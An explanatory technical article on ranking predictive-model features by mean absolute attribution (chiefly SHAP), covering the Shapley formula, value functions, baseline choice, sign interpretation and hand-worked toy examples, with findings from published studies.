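# Ranking input features by mean absolute attribution: what the ranking measures and what it assumes

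## How is a ranking by mean absolute attribution computed?

A predictive model takes values for a set of input variables, called features, and returns a number. A hospital's risk model might take a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol and return a probability of death within ten years. A model with hundreds of features and thousands of decision trees is too large for anyone to tell which features matter by reading it. Feature attribution methods help by giving each feature, for one prediction at a time, a signed attribution score for how far it moved the prediction from a reference output. The reference is the input, or distribution of inputs, with which the method compares the case. For the hospital model, it could be all the patients in a data set, and the reference output would then be their average predicted risk. If that average is 12% and one patient's prediction is 30%, the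 scores add up to the difference of 18 percentage points, with perhaps +15 for age, +5 for blood pressure and −2 for cholesterol.

People who build a model, or train one to study a subject such as sepsis or concrete, usually want to know which features matter across all its predictions. The common method is to compute attribution scores for many samples, average the absolute values of the scores for each feature, and sort the features by that average. The average is the feature's mean absolute attribution, and it is normally shown in a bar chart with the longest bar on top. The best-known version uses SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) to explain single predictions.

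### The score for a single prediction

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a group of players fairly among its members. Here the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between the prediction and the reference output. Imagine that the features of one input become known one after another. Before any is known, the best available figure is the reference output. Each time a feature becomes known, the expected output shifts, and the feature that has just arrived gets the credit for the shift. The size of the shift depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival:

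φ_j(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v_x(S ∪ {j}) − v_x(S) ]

Here x is the input, d is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features without feature j, including the empty set. The value function v_x(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, this fraction is 1/2 for the empty set and 1/2 for the set containing the other feature. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

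The formula leaves the value function open. A model cannot run with blanks in its input, so a method has to fill in the absent features somehow, and there are two main ways of doing it:

- Interventional: v_x(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The absent features come from their distribution in the data, whatever values the present features have.
- Observational: v_x(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The absent features come from their distribution among inputs that share the present features' values.

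Suppose a model takes height and weight as inputs, and weight is the absent feature for a child who is 110 cm tall. Interventional SHAP draws the weight from the whole population, including adults, so some of the model's inputs combine a height of 110 cm with a weight of 90 kg. Observational SHAP draws the weight from people about 110 cm tall. The two value functions are equal if the features are statistically independent.

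Lundberg and Lee originally used the observational form. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the interventional form has since become dominant and that the most widely used software packages rely on it. This is partly because the observational form requires sampling from a conditional distribution, which is difficult, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) points out. The interventional form needs only a background sample, a set of data rows representing the reference distribution.

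Whichever value function a method uses, the scores for one input add up to its prediction minus the reference output:

Σ_j φ_j(x) = f(x) − v_x(∅), where v_x(∅) = E[ f(X) ]

The scores add up to the gap between v_x(∅) and f(x) because the expected output starts at v_x(∅) and ends at f(x) in every order of arrival. The shifts in each order therefore add up to that gap, and so do their averages over all orders. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and the SHAP literature calls it local accuracy. Shapley proved that no other rule combines it with three further properties: two features that make the same difference to every set get equal scores, a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Because of this last property, a program can score each tree in a forest of decision trees separately and add up the results.

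### From scores to a ranking

SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides, lays the scores out as a matrix with one row per observation and one column per feature. The ranking then takes one average per column. For n samples x_1 to x_n, the mean absolute attribution of feature j is

I_j = (1/n) Σ_i |φ_j(x_i)|

and the ranking lists the features from the largest I_j to the smallest. This is also how the global chart works in the SHAP software library, whose documentation page, SHAP's *bar plot*, takes a feature's importance to be its mean absolute value over all the samples that the user supplies. Some people use the sum in place of the mean. The order comes out the same, because n is the same for every feature. Squaring the scores before averaging is the other common summary, according to Whitehouse and colleagues, and it can change the order, since it gives large scores more weight.

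I_j has the units of the model's output, such as points of risk, dollars, or, for many classifiers, log odds. This puts a feature measured in millimetres and one measured in years on the same scale, which is much of the method's appeal. But I_j also depends on the analyst's choice of samples to average over, reference, value function, and algorithm, which may only approximate the Shapley values. Two people with the same model can therefore get different rankings without either having made a mistake.

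Nothing in the formula for I_j requires Shapley values. Any method that produces signed scores will do, and three others are common:

- LIME, as *midr* (2025) describes it, builds a simple surrogate model from the original model's predictions near one input, and the signed terms of a linear surrogate serve as scores.
- Gradient times input takes the slope of the output with respect to a feature, at the explained input, and multiplies it by the feature's value.
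- Integrated gradients averages that slope along the straight line from a baseline (a single reference input) to the explained input, and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that researchers have also proposed aggregating LIME scores. Aggregating SHAP scores is far more common, and most of the theory is about SHAP.

### Two small models worked by hand

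*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two models small enough to check by hand. Both predict a disease risk score from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough, and the four combinations are equally likely. Model A outputs 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. The reference output is the average output, which is 20 for model A and 25 for model B. Because fever and cough are independent, the interventional and observational scores are the same.

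For a patient with both symptoms, model A's expected output is 20 when neither symptom is known. When only the fever is known, the patient may or may not have a cough, so the expected output is the average of 80 and 0, which is 40. When both are known, it is 80. Fever's credit is 40 − 20 = 20 if it is added first and 80 − 40 = 40 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 30. By symmetry, cough also scores 30, and the two scores add up to the 60-point difference between the prediction of 80 and the reference output of 20.

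For a patient with a cough and no fever, model B predicts 10. If only the cough is known, the expected output is the average of 90 and 10, or 50. If only the absence of fever is known, it is the average of 10 and 0, or 5. The score of cough is half of (50 − 25) plus half of (10 − 5), which is 15. The score of fever is half of (5 − 25) plus half of (10 − 50), which is −30. An absent symptom also gets a score, and here that score is the larger of the two in absolute value. The scores sum to −15, which is again the prediction minus the reference output. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

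| Patient | A: output | A: fever score | A: cough score | B: output | B: fever score | B: cough score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 35 |
| Fever only | 0 | 10 | −30 | 0 | 10 | −35 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | 10 | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| Mean absolute attribution | | 20 | 20 | | 20 | 25 |

In model A the features tie at 20. In model B cough comes first, with 25 against 20. Most people would want this order, since model B is model A plus 10 extra points for anyone with a cough. In model A the bars add up to 40, while a prediction differs from the reference output by 30 points on average, so the bars do not divide up a fixed total. Local accuracy holds for each patient's signed scores but is lost when we take their absolute values.

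Lundberg and colleagues built the example to show that older importance measures for trees can rank features in the wrong order. One such measure is gain, the total reduction in loss from all the places where a tree splits on a feature. Model A's tree splits on fever first, and model B's splits on cough first. If the labels equal the outputs and the loss is squared error, the gain of cough is 800 in model A and 625 in model B, so it falls even though cough matters more in model B. It is also below the gain of fever in model B, which is 800. Counting splits has the same defect, which Lundberg and colleagues call inconsistency in their 2018 paper. Lundberg and Lee had shown in 2017 that Shapley values avoid it. If a change to the model raises a feature's contribution or leaves it the same, whatever the other features are, the feature's Shapley value does not fall. This guarantee applies to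 the signed score for a single prediction. A negative score that rises towards zero shrinks in absolute value, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to an average of absolute values, although that average behaves well in the fever-and-cough models.

The 2018 paper also asked 34 people, recruited online and not selected for knowledge of machine learning, to divide model A's 60 points of extra risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley value.

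### Where the practice came from and how far it has spread

The 2017 paper was about explaining one prediction at a time. Averaging over a data set came with the papers on decision trees, in large part because they made the calculation faster. A ranking needs scores for every sample, and the direct calculation for a tree model takes time that doubles with each added feature. The 2018 paper introduced Tree SHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for trees without going through every set of features. It explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that general-purpose sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations on a single kidney-disease data set.

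Both papers then used the averages. The 2018 paper sorted the features of a survival model, trained on health data from 9,932 Americans, by the sum of their absolute SHAP values, with age at the top. The 2019 paper included the bar chart of average magnitudes for a similar mortality model, next to a plot with one dot per person for each feature. Both papers promoted the dot plot as new and treated the bar chart as the standard display, which leaves out the spread and direction of a feature's effects. The 2018 paper offered the dot plot as a replacement, but many later users kept the bar chart.

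Scientists in different fields now rank features this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give what they call an incomplete list of ten examples from 2022 to 2024, with four from the physical sciences, three from environmental science and three from medicine. One study predicted physiological age from routine blood and other measurements and picked out the top 20 of 48 variables. A wastewater treatment study chose 4 of 32 features to examine more closely. A study of alcohol misuse and brain images counted a feature as significant if its mean absolute SHAP value was at least twice the average over all features, which is a rule of thumb rather than a statistical test. Most of the ten studies focus on the highest-ranked features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that scientists often mention discarding the lowest-ranked features but are careful about doing it.

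There are counts of how often studies use SHAP, but not of how often they use this ranking. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) found 56 papers that used explanation methods to form scientific hypotheses, and 39 of them used SHAP. The search string included the word "SHAP", which probably raised the share. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies of lifestyle and health. Of these, 22 used an explanation method, and 21 of those used SHAP. The closest thing to a count of rankings is in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 75 studies of sepsis models in intensive care. Of these, 64 reported an explanation method, most often SHAP, and usually as a ranking for the whole model with little on individual patients.

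*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) applies the formula for I_j to a detector of machine-written peer reviews, to find the textual markers that most influence its verdicts. In *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) studied what makes the fatty particles that carry RNA medicines collect outside the liver. They gathered 476 particle recipes from 81 published studies, described each by 808 features, and trained three models to predict whether a recipe's particles end up mainly in the liver. For each model they computed mean absolute SHAP values on a held-out fifth of the data. They then took each feature's median rank across the three models and retrained all three on only the top 20.

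Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The random forest scored 0.866 both with all 808 features and with only 20. With the same reduction, XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, fell from 0.874 to 0.851, and logistic regression fell from 0.839 to 0.724. The list therefore worked well for the two tree-based models but badly for the linear model, even though the linear model's own scores had helped to produce it.

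### Three senses of reliance

Retraining of this kind shows how much information 20 features hold, but not how much the original random forest, which had all 808 inputs, used the other 788. Both quantities are called "importance", as are others. Even a model's reliance on a feature can mean three different things, which need separate names.

*Functional dependence* means that changing the feature can change the model's output. A model does not depend on a feature, over a given set of inputs, if any two inputs in the set that differ only in that feature have the same output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call such a feature safe to discard. One such pair with different outputs is enough to establish dependence. Model B depends on fever because fever changes its output by 80 points for a patient with a cough, even though it changes nothing for a patient without one. Functional dependence is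 a yes-or-no property, so it cannot rank features. A mean absolute attribution of zero does not always rule it out, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove for interventional SHAP.

*Output influence* is how far the feature typically moves the model's output. This is the sense closest to what I_j measures, always relative to a reference and a value function. Because it describes the typical effect, it depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose that only one patient in ten has a fever, while half still have a cough and the two remain independent. Model A is unchanged and still treats its two inputs alike, but the mean absolute attribution falls from 20 to 7.2 for fever and from 20 to 4.0 for cough.

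*Predictive reliance* is how much the model's error rises when the feature is withheld. Permutation importance measures it by shuffling the feature's values across samples and recording the increase in error. Whitehouse and colleagues describe two other measures, SAGE and SPVIM, which apply Shapley's formula to predictive performance instead of the model's output. Any measure of predictive reliance needs the true outcomes, which the formula for I_j does not use.

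The toy models show that the last two senses can agree or disagree. If symptoms are equally likely, as before, and every patient's true risk is exactly what model B outputs, the model's mean squared error is 0. Withholding a feature, by averaging the output over its possible values, raises the error to 800 for fever and 1,025 for cough, the same order as the bars. If every patient's true risk is instead 25, whatever the symptoms, the scores don't change and cough still leads at 25, but withholding cough cuts the error from 1,425 to 400.

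## What do positive and negative scores mean?

A positive attribution score means that the feature's value raised this output relative to the reference output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Other features can outweigh that effect. In model A, a patient with a fever and no cough has a score of +10 for the fever and −30 for the absent cough, so the output is 0, which is 20 points below the reference output.

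The sign of a score depends on the baseline as well as the model. Suppose a model's output includes the term 2x, nothing else in the model involves x, and the explained input has x = 5. With a baseline of x = 3, the term rises from 6 to 10, so the score is +4. With a baseline of x = 8, it falls from 16 to 10, so the score is −6. For any linear term wx, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give a score of w(x − r), where r is the baseline value of x. For interventional SHAP with a background sample, r is the mean of x in that sample.

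A positive score means that a feature raises the model's output, whether or not a higher output is good. In a model of death risk, positive scores raise the predicted risk. *FakeSpotter* (2026) presents a detector of viral misinformation in which a positive score pushes a text towards being classified as misinformation. If the detector's output were instead the log odds that a text is true, every sign would flip, but the ranking by mean absolute attribution would stay the same.

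A positive score also doesn't mean that the feature supports the correct answer. The calculation never uses the true outcome, so a wrong prediction gets its scores in the same way as a right one. (If the explained quantity is the model's loss, a positive score means that the feature raised the error.)

A feature can have a positive score even when raising its value would lower the output. For example, the term −2x has a score of +6 at x = 5 with a baseline of 8, because it rises from −16 to −10. The score is positive because x is below its baseline, yet any increase in x lowers the output. A score depends on the change between the baseline and the input, which may be far apart, while the effect of a small increase depends on the slope at the input.

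Mistakes like these appear in published research. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of these treated the explanations as evidence about the real relationships behind the data. One study the reviewers cite suggests that customers are more likely to leave if they have high values for the features with large SHAP values. That does not follow, even for the model's predictions, because a low feature value can also produce a large positive score.

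### Models with several classes

A classifier with several classes has one output per class, and each output has its own attribution scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, computes attribution scores for an object recogniser only for the class with the highest output. The same pixels would have had different scores, often with different signs, for the class with the second-highest output.

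When the outputs are probabilities, a feature's scores add up to zero across the classes. This is because the probabilities always sum to 1, the scores for a sum of outputs are the sums of the scores for each output, and every feature scores zero in a model that always outputs 1. For example, stripes in a photo might score +0.30 for zebra, −0.25 for horse and −0.05 for donkey. With two classes, a feature's scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so both classes have the same ranking. With three or more, each class can have a different ranking, and a single bar chart for the whole model needs a rule for combining the scores across classes.

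### A single baseline and its blind spot

Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by the feature's distance from a single baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the baseline to represent the absence of any signal, so they used a black image for object recognition and all-zero vectors in place of words for text. They also advised developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. If it is, the scores add up to roughly the model's output for the input being explained, and a reader can interpret them almost without reference to the baseline.

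Readers who forget the baseline can misinterpret a score's sign. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a network grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Pixels inside the lesions have negative scores, and pixels around the edges have positive ones. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. The negative scores come from comparing the lesions' interiors with black pixels, so they don't show that the network treats lesions as signs of health.

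Multiplying by the distance from the baseline also means that a feature equal to its baseline value scores zero, however the model uses it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a black baseline, which gives the black parts of a killer whale no credit for the label "killer whale". It also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, but blood sugar scores zero if its baseline is also 0. Shapley values with a single baseline have the same problem, since replacing a value with an identical one changes nothing, whatever order the features are added in. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any feature equal to 0, because it multiplies the slope by the value itself.

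This is partly intended. If the baseline stands for absence, a feature at its baseline is absent and should get no credit. This becomes a problem when the baseline value carries information. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give an example from recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where the absence of normal pressure waves is the sign of disease. An all-zero baseline looks like the disease, so the scores shrink towards zero in the very regions a doctor needs to see.

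A sample in which a feature equals its baseline adds zero to that feature's mean absolute attribution. The choice of baseline can also reverse a ranking. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 4 or 6 and x₂ is 0 or 4, each equally often. With a baseline of zero for both features, the scores equal the feature values, and their averages are 5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. If the baselines are instead the feature means, 5 and 2, the scores are ±1 for x₁ and ±2 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. The zero baseline includes the large amount that x₁ adds in every sample, whereas the mean baseline counts only differences between samples. Which ranking is better depends on what the analyst wants to know.

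### Many references in place of one

Using a background sample avoids having to pick a single baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that an interventional Shapley score computed with a background sample is the average of the feature's scores with each background row as the baseline. If the background rows in the 2x example have x = 3 and x = 8, the scores are +4 and −6, which average to −1. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a similar approach for integrated gradients, called expected gradients, which averages over baselines from the training data. With this method, a black pixel can get a non-zero score, because most of the training images are not black at that spot.

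Averaging over reference rows can cancel real effects. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. Yet when the prediction was compared with one reference row at a time, the hour had the largest absolute score in more than 60% of cases. The hour was busier than some reference hours and quieter than others, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Mean absolute attribution doesn't prevent this, because it drops the sign only after SHAP has averaged over the references.

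With a small background sample, even the sign of a score may be uncertain. For the same prediction, 100 randomly chosen rows gave the hour a score of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. Adding rows from the same source reduces this error, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that using rows from a different source changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

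In Merrick and Taly's view, an attribution explains why a model gave one output in contrast to certain others, and the person asking should choose those others rather than look for a neutral reference. To explain why an essay got a B+, for example, one would compare it only with essays that got an A−, the next grade up. They applied this to a high-income applicant whom a lending model had rejected with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with all applications, whose average prediction was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they used only accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, those attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. An applicant who saw only the first set of attributions would think that credit score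 and income had nothing to do with the rejection.

Badly chosen reference values can dominate a score. Merrick and Taly also explained a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, capital gains scored −0.03 when the reference values came from the real data, but −0.79 when they were drawn evenly from each feature's whole range. The score changed because the person, like more than 90% of people in the data, had no capital gains, while nearly all the artificial references had some.

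### Can an analyst test which reference is best?

Recent work has not settled on a standard reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral point, and that switching the reference between zero, the mean and the median can change the scores fundamentally. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the mean can be highly atypical. For example, if half of the people in a data set own a home, the mean represents a person who owns half a home. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) builds a background sample from the readings most similar to each anomaly, which is similar to Merrick and Taly's advice.

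Geiger and colleagues instead use a generative model to produce a healthy version of each medical image, which serves as the baseline for integrated gradients. They tested this on pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans with the diseased regions marked. With an all-zero baseline, 85%, 92% and 65% of the total attribution was outside the marked regions. With the best healthy baseline for each data set, the shares fell to 72%, 85% and 60%. Overlap with the marked regions is an imperfect test, since a model may be using something elsewhere in the image.

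Other tests themselves depend on the reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 on one benchmark with a black reference and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image, where higher is better. A common test, deletion, replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the output falls, but the replacement pixels are also a reference. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images, and found that the order of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that, for linear models, integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the best possible methods if the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient is best if the test adds random noise to the pixels instead. Choosing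 a reference with this kind of test therefore requires assuming one first.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that it makes little difference whether the background rows come from the training data or the full data set if the two have the same distribution. It adds that heavily skewed or manipulated background data can distort the scores substantially. Readers need to know the reference to interpret a score's sign, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the reference with the scores.

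### Importance without a direction

A ranking by mean absolute attribution leaves out the signs, and many readers would like them back in the form of one direction per feature: more income, higher predicted price. For some features there is no such direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a model of two independent features, both with a mean of zero and a variance of one:

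f = a(X₁² − E[X₁²]) + cX₂

The distribution of X₁ is symmetric around zero. Because the features are independent and their effects simply add up, the SHAP score of each feature is its own part of the formula. The mean absolute attributions are therefore

I₁ = |a| E|X₁² − E[X₁²]| and I₂ = |c| E|X₂|

and X₁ ranks first if a is large enough. Now fit a straight line to the model's output. The slope for X₁ is E[X₁f], which is

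a(E[X₁³] − E[X₁]E[X₁²]) + cE[X₁X₂] = 0

Both odd moments of X₁ are zero by symmetry, and the last term is zero because the features are independent, so X₁, the top feature, has no linear direction. The second feature, X₂, has one, with slope c.

The same thing happens in a simple numerical example if we drop the requirement that X₁ have a variance of one. Let X₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let X₂ be −1 or 1, and set a = 3 and c = 1. The average of X₁² is 2/3, so X₁ scores +1, −2 and +1 at its three values, and its mean absolute attribution is 4/3. X₂ scores −1 or +1, so its mean absolute attribution is 1. X₁ has a strong and perfectly regular effect, but it is U-shaped. Body temperature could have such an effect in a risk model, since very low and very high values are both dangerous.

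Kim and colleagues propose a table to show which of the important features have a clear direction. They first rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top few. They then put everything on a common scale and fit a linear regression to the model's own outputs, using only those features. Each row gives a feature's SHAP importance, its regression coefficient, a confidence interval and a p-value. If the interval includes zero, the direction is ambiguous. Two further checks show how far to trust the coefficients. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces. Stability measures how little the coefficients change when the regression is refitted to random resamples of the data, with 1 meaning no change.

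Their table for a random forest that predicts Californian house prices has a fidelity of 0.765:

| Feature | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 |
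| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 |

Average occupancy, the number of people per household, ranks second but has no clear direction. Latitude and longitude rank lower and have large, stable coefficients.

In four experiments, Kim and colleagues examined how common such cases are and how well the table handles them. The first used artificial data with two linear features and several others that had no direction of their own or only copied other features. Over 100 repetitions, about 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction. The regression always gave the linear features the right sign, but about 7% of the time it gave a strong direction to features that had none. The second experiment combined the features of seven real data sets with artificial outcomes. The coefficients had the right sign at least 90% of the time in six of them, but only 75% in the California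 housing data.

In the third experiment, which used the real outcomes, the share of top-ranked features with an ambiguous direction ranged from 0% for aircraft-wing noise and power-plant output to 36% for bicycle rentals, which also had the lowest fidelity, 0.40. The fourth experiment showed that higher fidelity does not always come with higher stability. The housing regression had a fidelity of 0.78 and the lowest stability, 0.64, while the bicycle regression had a fidelity of 0.40 and a stability of 0.89.

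Each coefficient in the table holds the other selected features constant, so its sign can change when a correlated feature enters or leaves the list. Kim and colleagues point out that the p-values do not account for the earlier selection of the top features. The intervals also narrow as the sample grows, so with enough data, a slightly lopsided U-shaped effect will appear in the table as positive or negative because its slope is not exactly zero.

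### What the plots add

A beeswarm plot is the usual way to show direction. It has one dot per sample for each feature, positioned horizontally by score and coloured by the feature's value. For a feature with a steady upward effect, the colours run from low values on the left to high values on the right. In *FakeSpotter*, for example, long texts with a high value for narrative turning points almost always had a positive SHAP value for that feature. For the U-shaped X₁, the lowest and highest values would sit together on the right and the middle ones on the left. A dependence plot shows the shape more clearly because it plots the feature's score against its value.

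Both plots therefore contain information that a single coefficient omits. For average occupancy, the table shows no clear slope, and a dependence plot could show whether the reason is a curve, a few extreme households or an interaction with another feature. The drawback is that people judge plots by eye. In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) reviewed recent papers and found that many selected features subjectively and interpreted the plots without a statistical test. Their software tests each feature's pattern, which is another way to combine the two approaches.

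Even a clear slope in a dependence plot can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP score for age rises with age. But raising that patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk.

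Raising a feature can raise its score while lowering the model's output. Let f = x₁x₂, with independent features whose averages are 0 and 3, and take a sample with x₂ = −1. The output is −x₁ and the reference output is 0. If we add feature 1 first, the expected output goes from 0 to 3x₁. If we add it second, the output goes from 0 to −x₁. Its score is the average of these two changes, which is x₁. Raising x₁ from 2 to 3 therefore raises its score from +2 to +3 but lowers the output from −2 to −3. Feature 2's score is −2x₁, so it falls from −4 to −6, which accounts for the difference.

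This cannot happen in an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each feature. In such a model, the dependence plot follows the change in the output exactly. For other models, Günther and colleagues suggest adding two lines to the plot. They take a group of similar patients, vary the age of each one, and draw the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If the lines stay close together, the slope of the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age in that group.

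## Why take the absolute value before averaging?

Positive and negative scores tend to cancel when they are averaged. In model A, the four fever scores of +30, +10, −30 and −10 average 0, while their absolute values average 20. The mean score is also 0 for any feature of any model when the explained samples follow the reference distribution. Ranking by signed mean would then tie all the features, including those the model ignores. Taking the absolute value after averaging would not break the tie, because every mean would still be 0.

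### Why the scores cancel

For observational SHAP, the value function v_x(S) averages out over all samples to the overall expected output, whatever S is. Adding feature j to a set therefore changes nothing on average:

E[ v_X(S ∪ {j}) − v_X(S) ] = E[f(X)] − E[f(X)] = 0

The Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences, so it averages zero too.

The same proof applies to the interventional value function when features are independent, because it then equals the observational one. When features are dependent, the proof fails because the average of the interventional v_x(S) is the average output for artificial rows that take the features in S from one sample and the rest from another, which can differ from the average output for real rows. Each feature's signed mean is still exactly zero, but for a different reason.

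The argument starts from Merrick and Taly's result, which *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also proves, that an interventional score is an average of single-baseline scores. Take two rows, x and b. To explain x with b as the baseline, switch the features one at a time from b's values to x's values, and credit each feature with the change in output. To explain b with x as the baseline, go back along the same path. The model receives the same inputs in reverse order, so each feature gets the same change with the opposite sign. Averaging over all orders gives

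φ_j(x, b) = −φ_j(b, x)

If the explained samples and the background rows come from the same distribution, each pair is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped, so each feature's positive and negative scores cancel in the average.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) gives a formula that shows the signed mean is 0 for a model with an interaction, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the interventional score of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ. The average of x₁ is 0 and the average of x₁x₂ is ρ, so the signed mean is 0 + ρ − ρ = 0.

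The original Tree SHAP, by Lundberg and colleagues, uses a different value function, under which the features' signed means must sum to zero but need not each be zero. When a feature is absent, the algorithm follows both branches of every split on that feature and weights them by their shares of the training samples. Suppose that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. For model A's tree, which splits on fever first, the signed mean is then +6 for fever and −6 for cough. Model A treats the two symptoms identically, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the splits, and a ranking by signed mean would be misleading rather than uninformative.

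### When the signed mean carries information

The scores cancel because the samples resemble the reference. With a single fixed baseline, the features' signed means add up to the average prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. For a linear term wx with baseline r, the signed mean is w(E[x] − r). If x is never below r, every score has the same sign, and the signed mean equals the mean absolute attribution in magnitude. If the scores change sign, the signed mean is smaller in magnitude. A wide gap between the two magnitudes therefore means the feature raises some predictions well above the baseline output and lowers others well below it.

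The reference can also be a different population. Suppose a lender explains this year's applications using last year's as the background sample, and the average predicted default risk has risen from 5% to 8%. The signed means add up to that 3-point rise and divide it among the features, perhaps +4 percentage points for debt and −1 for income. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) adapts Shapley values and integrated gradients to explain such changes.

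The average of signed scores can also be informative when the explained output changes from sample to sample. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains the probability that a classifier gives to each sample's true label, and averages the signed scores. For example, a spam filter might have one feature, whether an email contains a link. Half of the emails are spam, all the spam has links and no other email does, and the filter always gives the true label a probability of 0.9. If the explained output is the probability of spam, the link feature scores +0.4 on spam and −0.4 on other emails, which averages 0. If it is the probability of the true label, the feature scores +0.4 on every email, so the average is +0.4. This equals the filter's accuracy when it draws labels at random from its own probabilities (0.9) minus its accuracy without the feature (0.5).

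### Weight, spread and units

A linear model shows what mean absolute attribution measures. Let f(x) = w₀ + Σ_k w_k x_k. Under interventional SHAP, adding feature j to any set replaces w_j E[x_j] with w_j x_j and leaves every other term alone. All its marginal contributions are therefore equal, and

φ_j = w_j (x_j − E[x_j])

I_j = |w_j| E|x_j − E[x_j]|

The first factor of I_j is how strongly the model responds to the feature, and the second is how much the feature varies in the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the formula for φ_j does not hold for observational SHAP, where learning one feature's value also shifts the expected values of the features correlated with it.

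Multiplying the weight by the spread cancels the feature's units. Suppose a model adds $3,000 to the price of a house for every square metre and $20,000 for every bathroom. Bathrooms rank first by weight alone. Now suppose floor area differs from its mean by 30 square metres on average, and the number of bathrooms by 0.6. The mean absolute attributions are then $90,000 for floor area and $12,000 for bathrooms, so floor area ranks first. Measuring the area in square feet would divide the weight by about 10.8 and multiply the spread by the same number, so the $90,000 would not change.

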